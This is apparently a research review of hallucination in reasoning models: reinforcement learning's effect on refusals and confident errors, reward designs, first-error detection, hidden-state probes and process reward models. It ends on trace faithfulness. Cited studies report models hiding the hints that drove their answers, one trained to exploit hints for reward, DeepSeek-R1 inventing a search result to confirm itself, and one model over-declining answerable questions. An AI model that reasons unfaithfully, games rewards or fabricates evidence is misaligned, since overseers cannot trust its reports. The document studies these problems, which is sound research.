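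These comparisons are weak evidence about training stages. Yao and colleagues did not train any of the models, and they warn that the data, the number of updates and the training settings all varied. The companies' flagship models, which make up most of the first group, probably had broader training data than research models built for mathematics. The Qwen3-32B comparison can't show an effect of training, because both scores come from the same weights.

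The scores also measure accuracy, not hallucination. A model that repeats itself until it reaches its output limit has failed to answer, but it hasn't asserted anything false. Accuracy and hallucination can also rise together. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. If after training it gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and declines 5, it is more accurate but gives two and a half times as many false answers.

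Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reported less favorable results for DeepSeek-R1. On TruthfulQA, 45.2% of its answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval, where the model had to choose the correct answer from two options, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 70.6%.

Some of their other results are questionable. A small distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored only 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%. Ignorance can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model may often have failed to state its choice in the expected form. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is also a counterexample to the general claim, since it did better than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests in their table.

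In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else matched, improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. They found none. They point out that this leaves the trade-off unresolved and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

### The same model before and after training

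There is better evidence that reinforcement learning makes models decline to answer less often. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on unanswerable questions before and after. Refusals fell sharply in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

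In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the reader must use the average of the rest to work out which number was erased. The original problem says that the list starts at 1. With this detail removed, the problem has no single answer, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. This is a hallucination by the definition used so far, because nothing in the prompt supports the assumption.

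Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering those with "I don't know". Each cell in the table gives the figure for standard training first, then the figure for the mixture.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition mathematics |
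|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 73% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% | 55% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% / 90% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% | 57% / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 75% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% | 15% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 1% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 57% / 47% |

This is strong causal evidence that the choice of problems and rewards affects whether a model declines to answer. The loss of accuracy is less certain. The competition test has only 40 questions, and the smallest model lost 10 points on it even though it barely learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems, so at least some of the losses may be noise.

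The models scored highly on unanswerable factual questions, but the study included no answerable ones for comparison. The models had trained only on mathematics, so a model that had learned to refuse anything unfamiliar would also have scored close to 100%.

Studies of released models agree that reasoning training reduces refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models were worse than the instruction-tuned models they came from at declining to answer when appropriate, even in areas their training covered, such as mathematics. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes a similar gap to reasoning fine-tuning.

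Ordinary post-training can also make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the model gave its wrong answer an average token probability of at least 0.95. These errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning, rising from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B.

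Confident right answers also became more common, but by much less than confident wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from about 3% to 26%. Removing the chat formatting reduced confident errors, but there were still at least four times as many as in the base models, so the change is partly in the weights. Someone comparing a base model with a reasoning model could therefore blame reasoning training for harm that ordinary tuning also causes.

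### Training or longer thinking?

Reasoning models are trained differently from other models, but they also write more before they answer. If the longer traces cause the extra hallucinations, letting the same trained model reason for longer should make it hallucinate more. If the training causes them, they could appear even when the model reasons briefly.

Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real names to make 62,411 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and dropped any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. They counted any response that didn't decline as a hallucination. The table gives the rates for invented technical terms.

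| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
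| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

The two models that Jung and Gonen classed as reasoning models, DeepSeek's and GPT-OSS, hallucinated more than most of the others when the question presumed the term was real. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did better with medium reasoning than with low, so longer thinking can't fully explain the high rates.

This doesn't prove that training for reasoning is the explanation. Jung and Gonen did not compare the reasoning models with their own base models, and the highest rates in the table belong to Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model. Size could also matter, since Llama's 70-billion-parameter model gave a meaning for 50.9% of the invented terms, almost twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter one. The comparison of thinking budgets is also incomplete, because GPT-OSS-20B often ran out of space at the medium setting and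 the rates cover only the answers it finished.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects more cleanly by turning thinking on and off in the same models. On TriviaQA, thinking changed Qwen3-8B's answer from wrong to right on 11.74% of the questions and from right to wrong on 7.50%. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking on, its reasoning led it to answer the United Kingdom.

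All five sizes of Qwen3 gained more answers from thinking than they lost. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, because the models generate words partly at random, so two runs in the same mode would also differ on some questions.

More thinking also helped Claude and DeepSeek on TrapQA, but it doesn't always help models decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* let the reasoning model s1.1 think for longer on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose, but its ability to recognize unanswerable problems stayed the same on one set and got worse on another. Extra thinking seems to help more reliably with recalling facts than with noticing that a question has no answer.

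### Learning from their own false statements

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce false statements in the trace. Suppose a model is asked to name the world's highest mountain. It writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and answers "Mount Everest". The answer is right, so GRPO makes the whole output more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such statements. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of articles and stories. For each training question, they took one false claim from a trace that led to a right answer and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as one option. They tested the model on these questions throughout training and calculated

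memorization score = average recall after the false claim was rewarded − recall just before

For instance, if a model chose the false claims 30% of the time before and 35% afterwards, the score would be 5 points. The average score was 4.83 points. For false claims from questions the models never trained on, the average was 0.17 points.

Correcting a false claim made almost no difference, with scores for retracted claims and the rest differing by at most 0.18 points in every model. When "none of the above" was an option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after the false claim had earned a reward. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, reduced the scores by only about half a point.

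Memorization was strongest on hard questions, as expected from the formula for the advantage. When one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each right attempt when seven are right. Training therefore reinforces a false claim much more strongly when it appears in a rare successful attempt.

The control group differs in more than the reward, because the models never practiced those questions. Comparing false claims from successful and failed attempts at the same questions would isolate the reward better. A model that picks a false claim from a list might never write it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to write the claims. Accuracy on new questions improved during training, by about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on the articles and stories. The study shows that models can learn falsehoods from their own traces, but not that this makes them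 less accurate overall.

### Changing the reward

If the reward is a source of hallucination, changing it should change how often models hallucinate. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge their own reasoning before answering. It rewarded "I don't know" only if none of 16 attempts at the question was right. A model lost a point for declining a question it could sometimes answer.

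The table compares this with a version that learned to reflect but not to decline. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), a commonsense test (StrategyQA) and a science test (ARC-Challenge).

| Test | Right: reflection only | Right: REIN | Wrong: reflection only | Wrong: REIN | Declined: REIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.2% | 85.0% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
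| MATH | 51.2% | 50.9% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 16.5% |
| StrategyQA | 70.3% | 69.2% | 29.7% | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.1% | 80.9% | 17.9% | 12.6% | 6.5% |

Nearly all the questions the model declined were ones the other version got wrong, or at least the two numbers match, so the model gave up few right answers. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. But these tests mostly require reasoning, and the method might work less well on obscure facts.

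Models can also learn to decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that could use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. Fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its rate of correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but afterwards it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. This was partly because it had been trained to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if it knew the answer itself.

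Li and Ng instead changed the reward for the reasoning trace. Their method checks each sentence of the trace against evidence from Wikipedia. Training discourages sentences that contradict the evidence when the final answer is right, and still encourages sentences that the evidence supports when the answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 35.7% to 75.5% on the MATH-500 mathematics test.

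Much of that gain could come from reinforcement learning in general. A fairer baseline is a model trained on the same data but rewarded only for right answers, and the new method beat it on both tests. So rewarding factual steps need not make a model worse at mathematics. But Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalizing every false sentence could suppress the trial and error that helps models solve hard problems.

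Rewards for factual accuracy are also easy to exploit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models rewarded only for factual precision learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. A reward that also covered detail and relevance cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six tests of long answers.

Wang and colleagues put answers written with and without thinking into the same GRPO group, so that training discourages thinking on questions where direct answers do better. Average accuracy on six factual tests rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions raised accuracy only to 23.3% and 27.9%, but even these small gains count against the idea that rewarding right answers necessarily makes a model less accurate about facts.

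The gain from mixing the two kinds of answer depended on training with questions where thinking made a clear difference. Qwen3-4B barely improved when the questions were chosen at random. The reward also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it gives the model no incentive to decline to answer.

Reasoning training may suppress models' ability to decline to answer without destroying it. Li and Gu (2026) observed in *AbstentionOPSD* that reasoning models often write in their traces that a premise is missing, then invent an assumption and answer anyway. Li and Gu trained Qwen3 models to imitate copies of themselves that were instructed to abstain. Ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem improved the models' ability to decline on seven benchmarks, including ones on history and graduate-level science. One problem can't have taught them to recognize missing information in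 all those subjects, so they must already have had much of that ability.

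## Where in a reasoning trace does an error begin?

In traces like those Li and Gu studied, a reader can identify the line where the model invents a premise. Researchers have tried to find such lines systematically because the first false line seems a natural place to look for the source of an error.

### Finding the first error

Researchers begin by splitting the trace into steps. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat each sentence as a step, while others split at line breaks or separate out every factual claim. A person or a strong language model then labels each step as right or wrong. If y_t is 1 when step t is wrong and 0 when it is right, the first error is

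τ = the smallest t for which y_t = 1

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short problem that illustrates this. The task is to add up the proper divisors of 284 (the smaller numbers that divide it exactly), then add up the proper divisors of the result. The first sum is 220 and the second, the answer, is 284. The table shows two invented traces that contain the same early mistake.

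| Step | A trace that fails | A trace that recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proper divisors of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. | The proper divisors of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. |
| 2 | They add up to 210. | They add up to 210. |
| 3 | The proper divisors of 210 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 14, 15, 21, 30, 35, 42, 70 and 105. | Wait, 71 + 142 = 213 and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so the sum is 220. |
| 4 | They add up to 366. | Apart from 220 itself, the divisors of 220 are 110, 55, 44, 22, 20, 11, 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1. |
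| 5 | The answer is 366. | They add up to 284, so the answer is 284. |

The first error is step 2 in both traces, but the labels for later steps depend on the labelling rule. Steps 3 and 4 of the failing trace are true statements about 210, so someone judging each step alone would mark them right. Lu, Pan and colleagues therefore add a second label for whether the trace as a whole has gone wrong by each step. In the failing trace this label stays at "wrong" from step 2 onwards, and in the other it returns to "right" at step 3. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, instead count every step after the first error as wrong, including the correction in the trace that recovers.

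The labels can also be biased. Lu, Pan and colleagues had Claude 4.5 label their traces and told it whether each final answer was right. A labeler that has been told the answer is wrong will probably find more errors in the steps before it. They also removed traces whose labels seemed illogical, such as those with a sudden, unexplained recovery. Human experts checked only a sample of the rest.

### Why errors don't simply add up

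Suppose each step has the same probability p of being wrong, whatever happened before. A trace of n steps then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in a 40-step trace is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Under this assumption, a long trace is likely to contain an error even if the model is very accurate at each step.

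The formula is unrealistic because errors in a trace depend on one another. One wrong sum makes further errors more likely, and a hard problem can cause errors at many steps while an easy one causes none. Models also correct some of their errors, so a trace that contains one may still end in the right answer.

Lu, Pan and colleagues found that about 13.7% of a small DeepSeek reasoning model's steps were wrong. Its traces averaged 32 steps, so the formula predicts an error in 99% of them, but only 48% of the final answers were wrong. The difference could arise solely because errors cluster in some traces. A hundred such traces would contain about 440 wrong steps, and if these all fell in the 48 traces with wrong answers, those traces would average about nine each and the other 52 would have none. The averages would also fit if most traces contained an error and about half of those still reached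 the right answer.

To follow errors as they develop, Lu, Pan and colleagues trained probes that use hidden states to predict labels for the current step and for the whole trace. In their examples, the score for the whole trace rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. They conclude that a trace is slow to recover once it has gone wrong. This may be true, but the training could have contributed to the pattern because it penalizes the probes when the whole-trace score is lower than the current-step score, but not when it is higher. This favors quick rises over quick falls.

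The single-step probe also missed many early errors, which matter most for finding a source. In Llama-3.1-8B, it caught about a third of the wrong steps in the first third of a trace and over 80% of those in the last third. Its AUROC was higher for the early steps (about 0.89, against 0.82), so a lower threshold would catch more early errors, though with more false alarms.

### False claims that survive checking

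Reasoning models often stop to check what they have written. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, argue that this can strengthen errors as well as remove them. They gave DeepSeek-R1 questions about Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered public documents that define internet standards. Every answer can be checked against these documents.

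They collected errors in two ways:

- Found errors: they asked simple factual questions, such as which document RFC 3866 replaced, five times each. They kept 439 of 702 questions on which the model was consistent and gave at least four wrong answers.
- Planted errors: they wrote "why" questions that contained three false facts each. They kept 484 of 863 questions on which at least four of the five answers failed to correct all three.

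The model corrected all three false facts in all five answers for only 92 of the 863 questions, or about 11%. This is a strict test, because missing one fact in one answer is enough to fail a question.

The trace about RFC 3866 contains an error that can be located. The document is about language tags in a directory protocol, but the model wrote that it changed the rules for email headers. The model then wavered over which older email standard the document might have replaced. To check, it quoted what it presented as the top result of a web search, with the wrong title. The model had made up the page, but it treated the page as confirmation and answered that RFC 3866 had replaced nothing.

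The table compares the two groups with traces that led to correct answers. Reflections are places where the model evaluates its own reasoning.

| Average per trace | Correct answers | Found errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

Traces with found errors had more than twice as many reflections as correct traces, but they were also longer. Per claim, both groups of wrong traces had about 1.5 times as many reflections as correct traces.

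These counts don't show that reflection causes errors. A model may be more likely to check a fact it is unsure of, so ignorance could produce both the reflections and the wrong answer. The correct traces also came from questions about why a standard works as it does, whereas the identified errors came from questions about details such as dates and document numbers. Lu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the model's confidence by reading traces rather than measuring it.

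Reflection also removed many errors. In the traces with found errors, the model corrected or rejected about 54% of its own false claims.

Even in traces that led to wrong answers, the model adopted only 26% of the planted false facts and corrected or rejected the rest. But it introduced about five false claims of its own per trace. Lu, Liu and colleagues found cases in which the model identified a planted fact as false, then made up other facts that let it still answer the question as asked.

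One question was why certain network nodes must verify a checksum to stop attackers from forging an authentication code. No such rule exists, because a checksum detects accidental damage and the authentication code has its own protection. This objection appeared several times in the model's trace, each time followed by an arrangement in which the checksum might matter. The final answer explained the rule as if it existed.

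### Correcting the trace by hand

If the first false claim causes the wrong answer, correcting it should lead to the right one. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 traces with wrong answers. They used OpenAI's o3 to find the first false claim in each, and kept only traces where five runs picked the same sentence. They then inserted a correction before, at or after the claim, deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue from there.

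The model accepted about 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the cases ended in a correct answer. Earlier corrections changed the reasoning that followed more than later ones did. In some cases, the model accepted the correction and then made a different mistake.

The researchers call this resistance to correction "chain disloyalty", but the low success rate has other possible explanations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, and a much smaller 14-billion-parameter model continued the edited ones. The smaller model may have lacked the facts it needed to finish. An answer also counted as wrong if it contained any factual error, so a correction could fix the first error and still count as a failure.

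The successes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Lu, Liu and colleagues don't report how often the smaller model reached the right answer from the same point without a correction. If it did so in 10% of cases, for example, the corrections would account for little more than half of the 22.5%. The experiment is still valuable because it is one of the few that change a trace instead of only labelling it.

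They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting a false claim near the start of 30 traces that had led to right answers. Sometimes the claim carried through to the final answer, but in other cases the model dropped it after a few steps and finished much as before.

### Facts the model gets right when asked alone

A reasoning trace can contain a false statement even when the model has the relevant fact. Hu and colleagues tested this on 2,500 mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When an answer was wrong, they used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to look for the earliest sentence that made the reasoning go wrong. If that sentence contained a factual or mathematical error, the larger model rewrote the step as a standalone question, which the researchers then gave to the small model.

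| Outcome | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.3% |
| Wrong at a step the model got right when asked alone | 22.8% |
| Wrong at a step the model also got wrong when asked alone | 3.8% |
| Wrong because a step contradicted the problem or the earlier reasoning | 7.1% |

So in about two thirds of its failures, the model went wrong at a step it could do correctly. When a different large model judged the same traces, the share was 59%. These errors resemble the knowledge-deployment failures in TrapQA.

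The "facts" here are mostly calculations, though. On the problem about 284, the base version of the small model found the first sum, 220, and correctly listed all 11 proper divisors of 220. It then added them incorrectly, getting 304 instead of 284.

Hu and colleagues blame interference from the surrounding reasoning, but their test can't distinguish this from a random slip. If a model gets one addition in a hundred wrong at random, it will almost certainly get the same addition right when asked again, with or without the surrounding text. To show that the context matters, they would also have to regenerate the step several times in its original place and compare the error rates.

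A second experiment gives their explanation some support. A language model added irrelevant but related statements to the problems, while keeping the answers the same. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on school mathematics and from 78.0% to 71.2% on a harder set. So extra context can cause errors, unless some of the additions accidentally changed the problems. But a model's own reasoning may not affect it in the same way as statements added to a problem.

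Training also reduced these errors. Hu and colleagues modified GRPO to give steps more credit if they agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Errors at steps the model could do alone fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of answers. They don't report the same figure for ordinary GRPO, which also made the model more accurate, so the new reward may account for only part of the drop.

### Measuring a jump in the hidden states

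Ordinary probes give one score to a whole answer. Alvarez and Baheri try to find the first wrong step by tracking how the hidden states change over the trace. They average the hidden states of the tokens in each step to get one vector per step, and the sequence of these vectors is the trace's trajectory. They propose that the vectors change in fairly regular ways during correct reasoning, and that the first error appears as an unusual jump.

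They reduce each list to 16 numbers, chosen to make first errors stand out from correct steps, and call the result z_t. They then describe each step by its position, its change from the step before, and how that change differs from the previous one:

φ_t = (z_t, z_t − z_{t−1}, z_t − 2z_{t−1} + z_{t−2})

The transport cost measures how far this description is from those of correct steps:

S(t) = average of (φ_t − Y)ᵀA(φ_t − Y) over the descriptions Y of correct steps

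The matrix A sets how much each part counts. In the simplest case, φ_t is a single number, A is 1, and S(t) is an average squared distance. If three correct steps have the values 1, 2 and 3, a new step with the value 2 has an S(t) of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A step with the value 6 has an S(t) of (25 + 16 + 9)/3, or about 16.67, and would look like an error.

The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Alvarez and Baheri give a small neural network several simpler measurements that summarize this cost, such as the size of the latest jump, rather than the cost itself. The network estimates the probability that each step is wrong, and the first step whose probability exceeds a threshold is the predicted first error.

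The detector has two versions. The "teacher" compares steps against the correct steps of the same trace, so it needs labels showing which steps are correct. It can show whether hidden states contain a signal, but it can't be used to find unknown errors. The "student" learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone. It reads the whole trace in both directions, so it can also use what comes after an error.

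The table shows how often each version found the first error, compared with a simple method based on the uncertainty of the model's token probabilities. The last two columns give the student's AUROC for labeling single steps, first when its training included the same dataset and then when it didn't.

| Dataset | First error: teacher | First error: student | First error: token uncertainty | Student's AUROC | Student's AUROC, dataset left out of training |
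|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 68.7% | 34.4% | 46.3% | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| PRM800K | 88.4% | 92.9% | 43.8% | 0.998 | 0.513 |
| HaluEval | 68.7% | 78.6% | 42.3% | 0.884 | 0.583 |
| TruthfulQA | 93.2% | 96.8% | 68.5% | 0.965 | 0.514 |

On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions made for finding the first error, the student did worse than token uncertainty. It scored much higher on other datasets, but those scores depend heavily on training on the same dataset. On PRM800K, another set of mathematical solutions, its accuracy at finding the first error fell from 92.9% to 9.7% when PRM800K was left out of training. The student had probably learned something particular to that dataset rather than a general sign of error.

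Alvarez and Baheri emphasize that the teacher transfers much better than the student, and conclude that the signal is general but hard to recover without labels. When they trained the teacher on one family of models and tested it on another, its AUROC stayed above 0.90, while the student's ranged from 0.33 to 0.59. But the teacher is given the correct steps of every new trace, which makes transfer far easier. Even with this help, its AUROC on ProcessBench, the most relevant dataset, fell from 0.91 to 0.59 when they left that dataset out of its training, so the case for a general signal looks weak there.

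The labeling rule may also inflate the AUROCs. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so late steps are labeled wrong more often than early ones, and a detector could do better than chance just by giving late steps higher scores. The results include no baseline that uses only a step's position.

### Process reward models and reasoning depth

A process reward model is a separate language model that someone has trained to grade reasoning one step at a time. It reads the question and the trace so far, and estimates

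r_t = P(step t is right | question, steps 1 to t)

A process reward model scores each step in a reasoning trace, and the first step whose score falls below a threshold is the predicted first error. The model gets its name because developers also use these scores as rewards in training.

A process reward model works from the text, so it can grade visible traces from models with private weights. Alvarez and Baheri's detector needs hidden states but no second language model. They object that process reward models require expensive human labels, although their own method also needs labeled steps for training. Their experiments didn't include a process reward model.

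Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, did compare a white-box method with process reward models, but on judging whole traces and not on finding the first error. Their method starts from a "reasoning score" for each step. They apply the logit lens to several late layers and measure how much each layer's token probabilities differ from the final ones:

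reasoning score = average of JSD(final probabilities, probabilities at a late layer)

The average covers the tokens in the step and the chosen layers. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of shallow pattern-matching, because the late layers change little, and a very high score as a sign of overthinking.

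They tested the first interpretation on arithmetic problems with an irrelevant remark added, such as a comment about the size of some fruit. Steps where the remark misled the model had lower scores on average. This shows that the score is related to one kind of mistake, but does not establish that it measures depth of reasoning.

In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, hallucinated traces had three typical features:

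- The reasoning score varied more in the early steps.
- Later steps paid more attention to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores.
- Among steps with very high reasoning scores, higher scores went with less predictable wording, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Sun and colleagues describe the second feature as returning to earlier incorrect steps. But they identified those steps by their unusual scores, without checking whether the steps were wrong.

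Their detector combines these features with the average reasoning score. The table gives its AUROC on traces from the same model, alongside the scores of a process reward model and GPT-4o, which both take the text as input.

| Detector | Mathematics | Science | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' method | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Process reward model | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
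| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The process reward model did worst on all three subjects. Its developers had trained it for mathematics, so the other two subjects are a hard test for it. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no access to hidden states, came close to the white-box method on two subjects and beat it on science.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can introduce an error by overthinking, when it checks a step that was already correct. They found that the step before a sharp rise in the reasoning score was often right and the step after it was often wrong. However, they took all these examples from traces they already knew were hallucinated, where later steps are more likely to be wrong anyway.

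### What a false statement does to later reasoning

Researchers can avoid having to find the first error by inserting one themselves. *PHRBENCH* (2026), a benchmark, adds one true or false statement to each of 460 questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. One question asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. Its false statement is that more branching raises an alcohol's boiling point, when branching generally lowers it.

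All 18 models in the study were less accurate with a false statement than with a true one, by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The table shows eight of them. The last column gives the share of responses in which the model identified and corrected the false statement.

| Model | Accuracy, true statement | Accuracy, false statement | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Corrected the statement |
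|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 7% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15% | 19.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 | 31% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% | 3.7% |

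*PHRBENCH* calls the larger accuracy losses in stronger models a "strong-model trap". The larger model lost more points in all three families in the table, but a model that gets few questions right has fewer points to lose. As a share of accuracy, the loss grew with size in Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 but was about the same in the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. The largest proportional loss was in GLM-4-9B, one of the weaker models.

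The comparison also combines the harm from false statements with any benefit from true ones. If stronger models make better use of helpful information, the gap between the two conditions will grow even if false statements do them no extra harm.

Larger models in the same family corrected the false statement more often, but they didn't always reach the right answer afterwards. Qwen3-235B corrected it in 39.1% of responses and went on to the right answer in 24.9% of all responses, so more than a third of its corrections were followed by a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 rarely corrected the statement, perhaps because its replies averaged only about 45 tokens.

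These results concern errors in the prompt, and a model may respond differently to its own false claims. A model has good reason to give weight to a user's statement, particularly when the user may have information the model lacks. Also, none of the 18 models is among the leading models of late 2026.

### When the first false line isn't the cause

Even a perfect method for finding the first false line could miss the source of an error, for example when the model leaves something out. Suppose a shop sells pens at $3 each, with 10% off orders of more than 20, and someone asks what 25 pens cost. The model writes that 25 pens at $3 each come to $75, and then that the total is $75. The second statement is the first false one, but the reasoning went wrong earlier, when the model left out the discount, and no line in the trace records that omission.

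The model's answer may also be fixed before it writes the false line. In the question about checksums, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have treated the rule as real from early in the trace, and its later false claims all helped to explain the rule. Correcting one of them might only lead the model to produce another. This could be one reason so few of Lu, Liu and colleagues' corrections worked. It can't be the whole reason, because corrections worked better for planted errors than for found ones, even though the question itself pushed the model towards a false answer in the planted cases.

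A better test would have the same model continue many times from just before the first false line, with nothing changed. If only 5 of 100 continuations repeated the error, it was probably a slip at that step. If 95 repeated it, or reached the same wrong answer by another route, the cause must lie earlier, in the question, an omission or an answer the model had already chosen. Hu and colleagues asked for the failed step on its own, and Lu, Liu and colleagues inserted corrections, but neither group reports this comparison.

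## Does a written reasoning trace show what caused the answer?

Even when researchers can identify the first false line in a trace, the model may not have relied on that line. Anyone who wants to use a trace to explain an error has to separate three questions:

1. Is the trace true?
2. Does it support the answer?
3. Did it produce the answer?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the prompt contains a data tag that gives the answer as Canberra. The model writes that the federal parliament sits in Canberra, then answers "Canberra". The trace is true and supports the answer, but it doesn't mention the tag, which determined the answer. Without the tag, the same model answers "Sydney", and with a tag that names Melbourne, it writes an equally fluent case for Melbourne.

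The third question concerns trace faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. It differs from faithfulness to a supplied document, and it doesn't require the trace to be true. If a model writes down a wrong sum and then uses it, the trace is false but faithful, and it contains a source of the error.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of trace faithfulness gives the model a known reason to change its answer. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They then calculate

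acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that switched to the hinted one

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in their test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

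Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions, which produced 10,276 switched answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. The table shows the results for five kinds of hint, with the same traces judged in two ways.

| What the hint claims | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then three other models |
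|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

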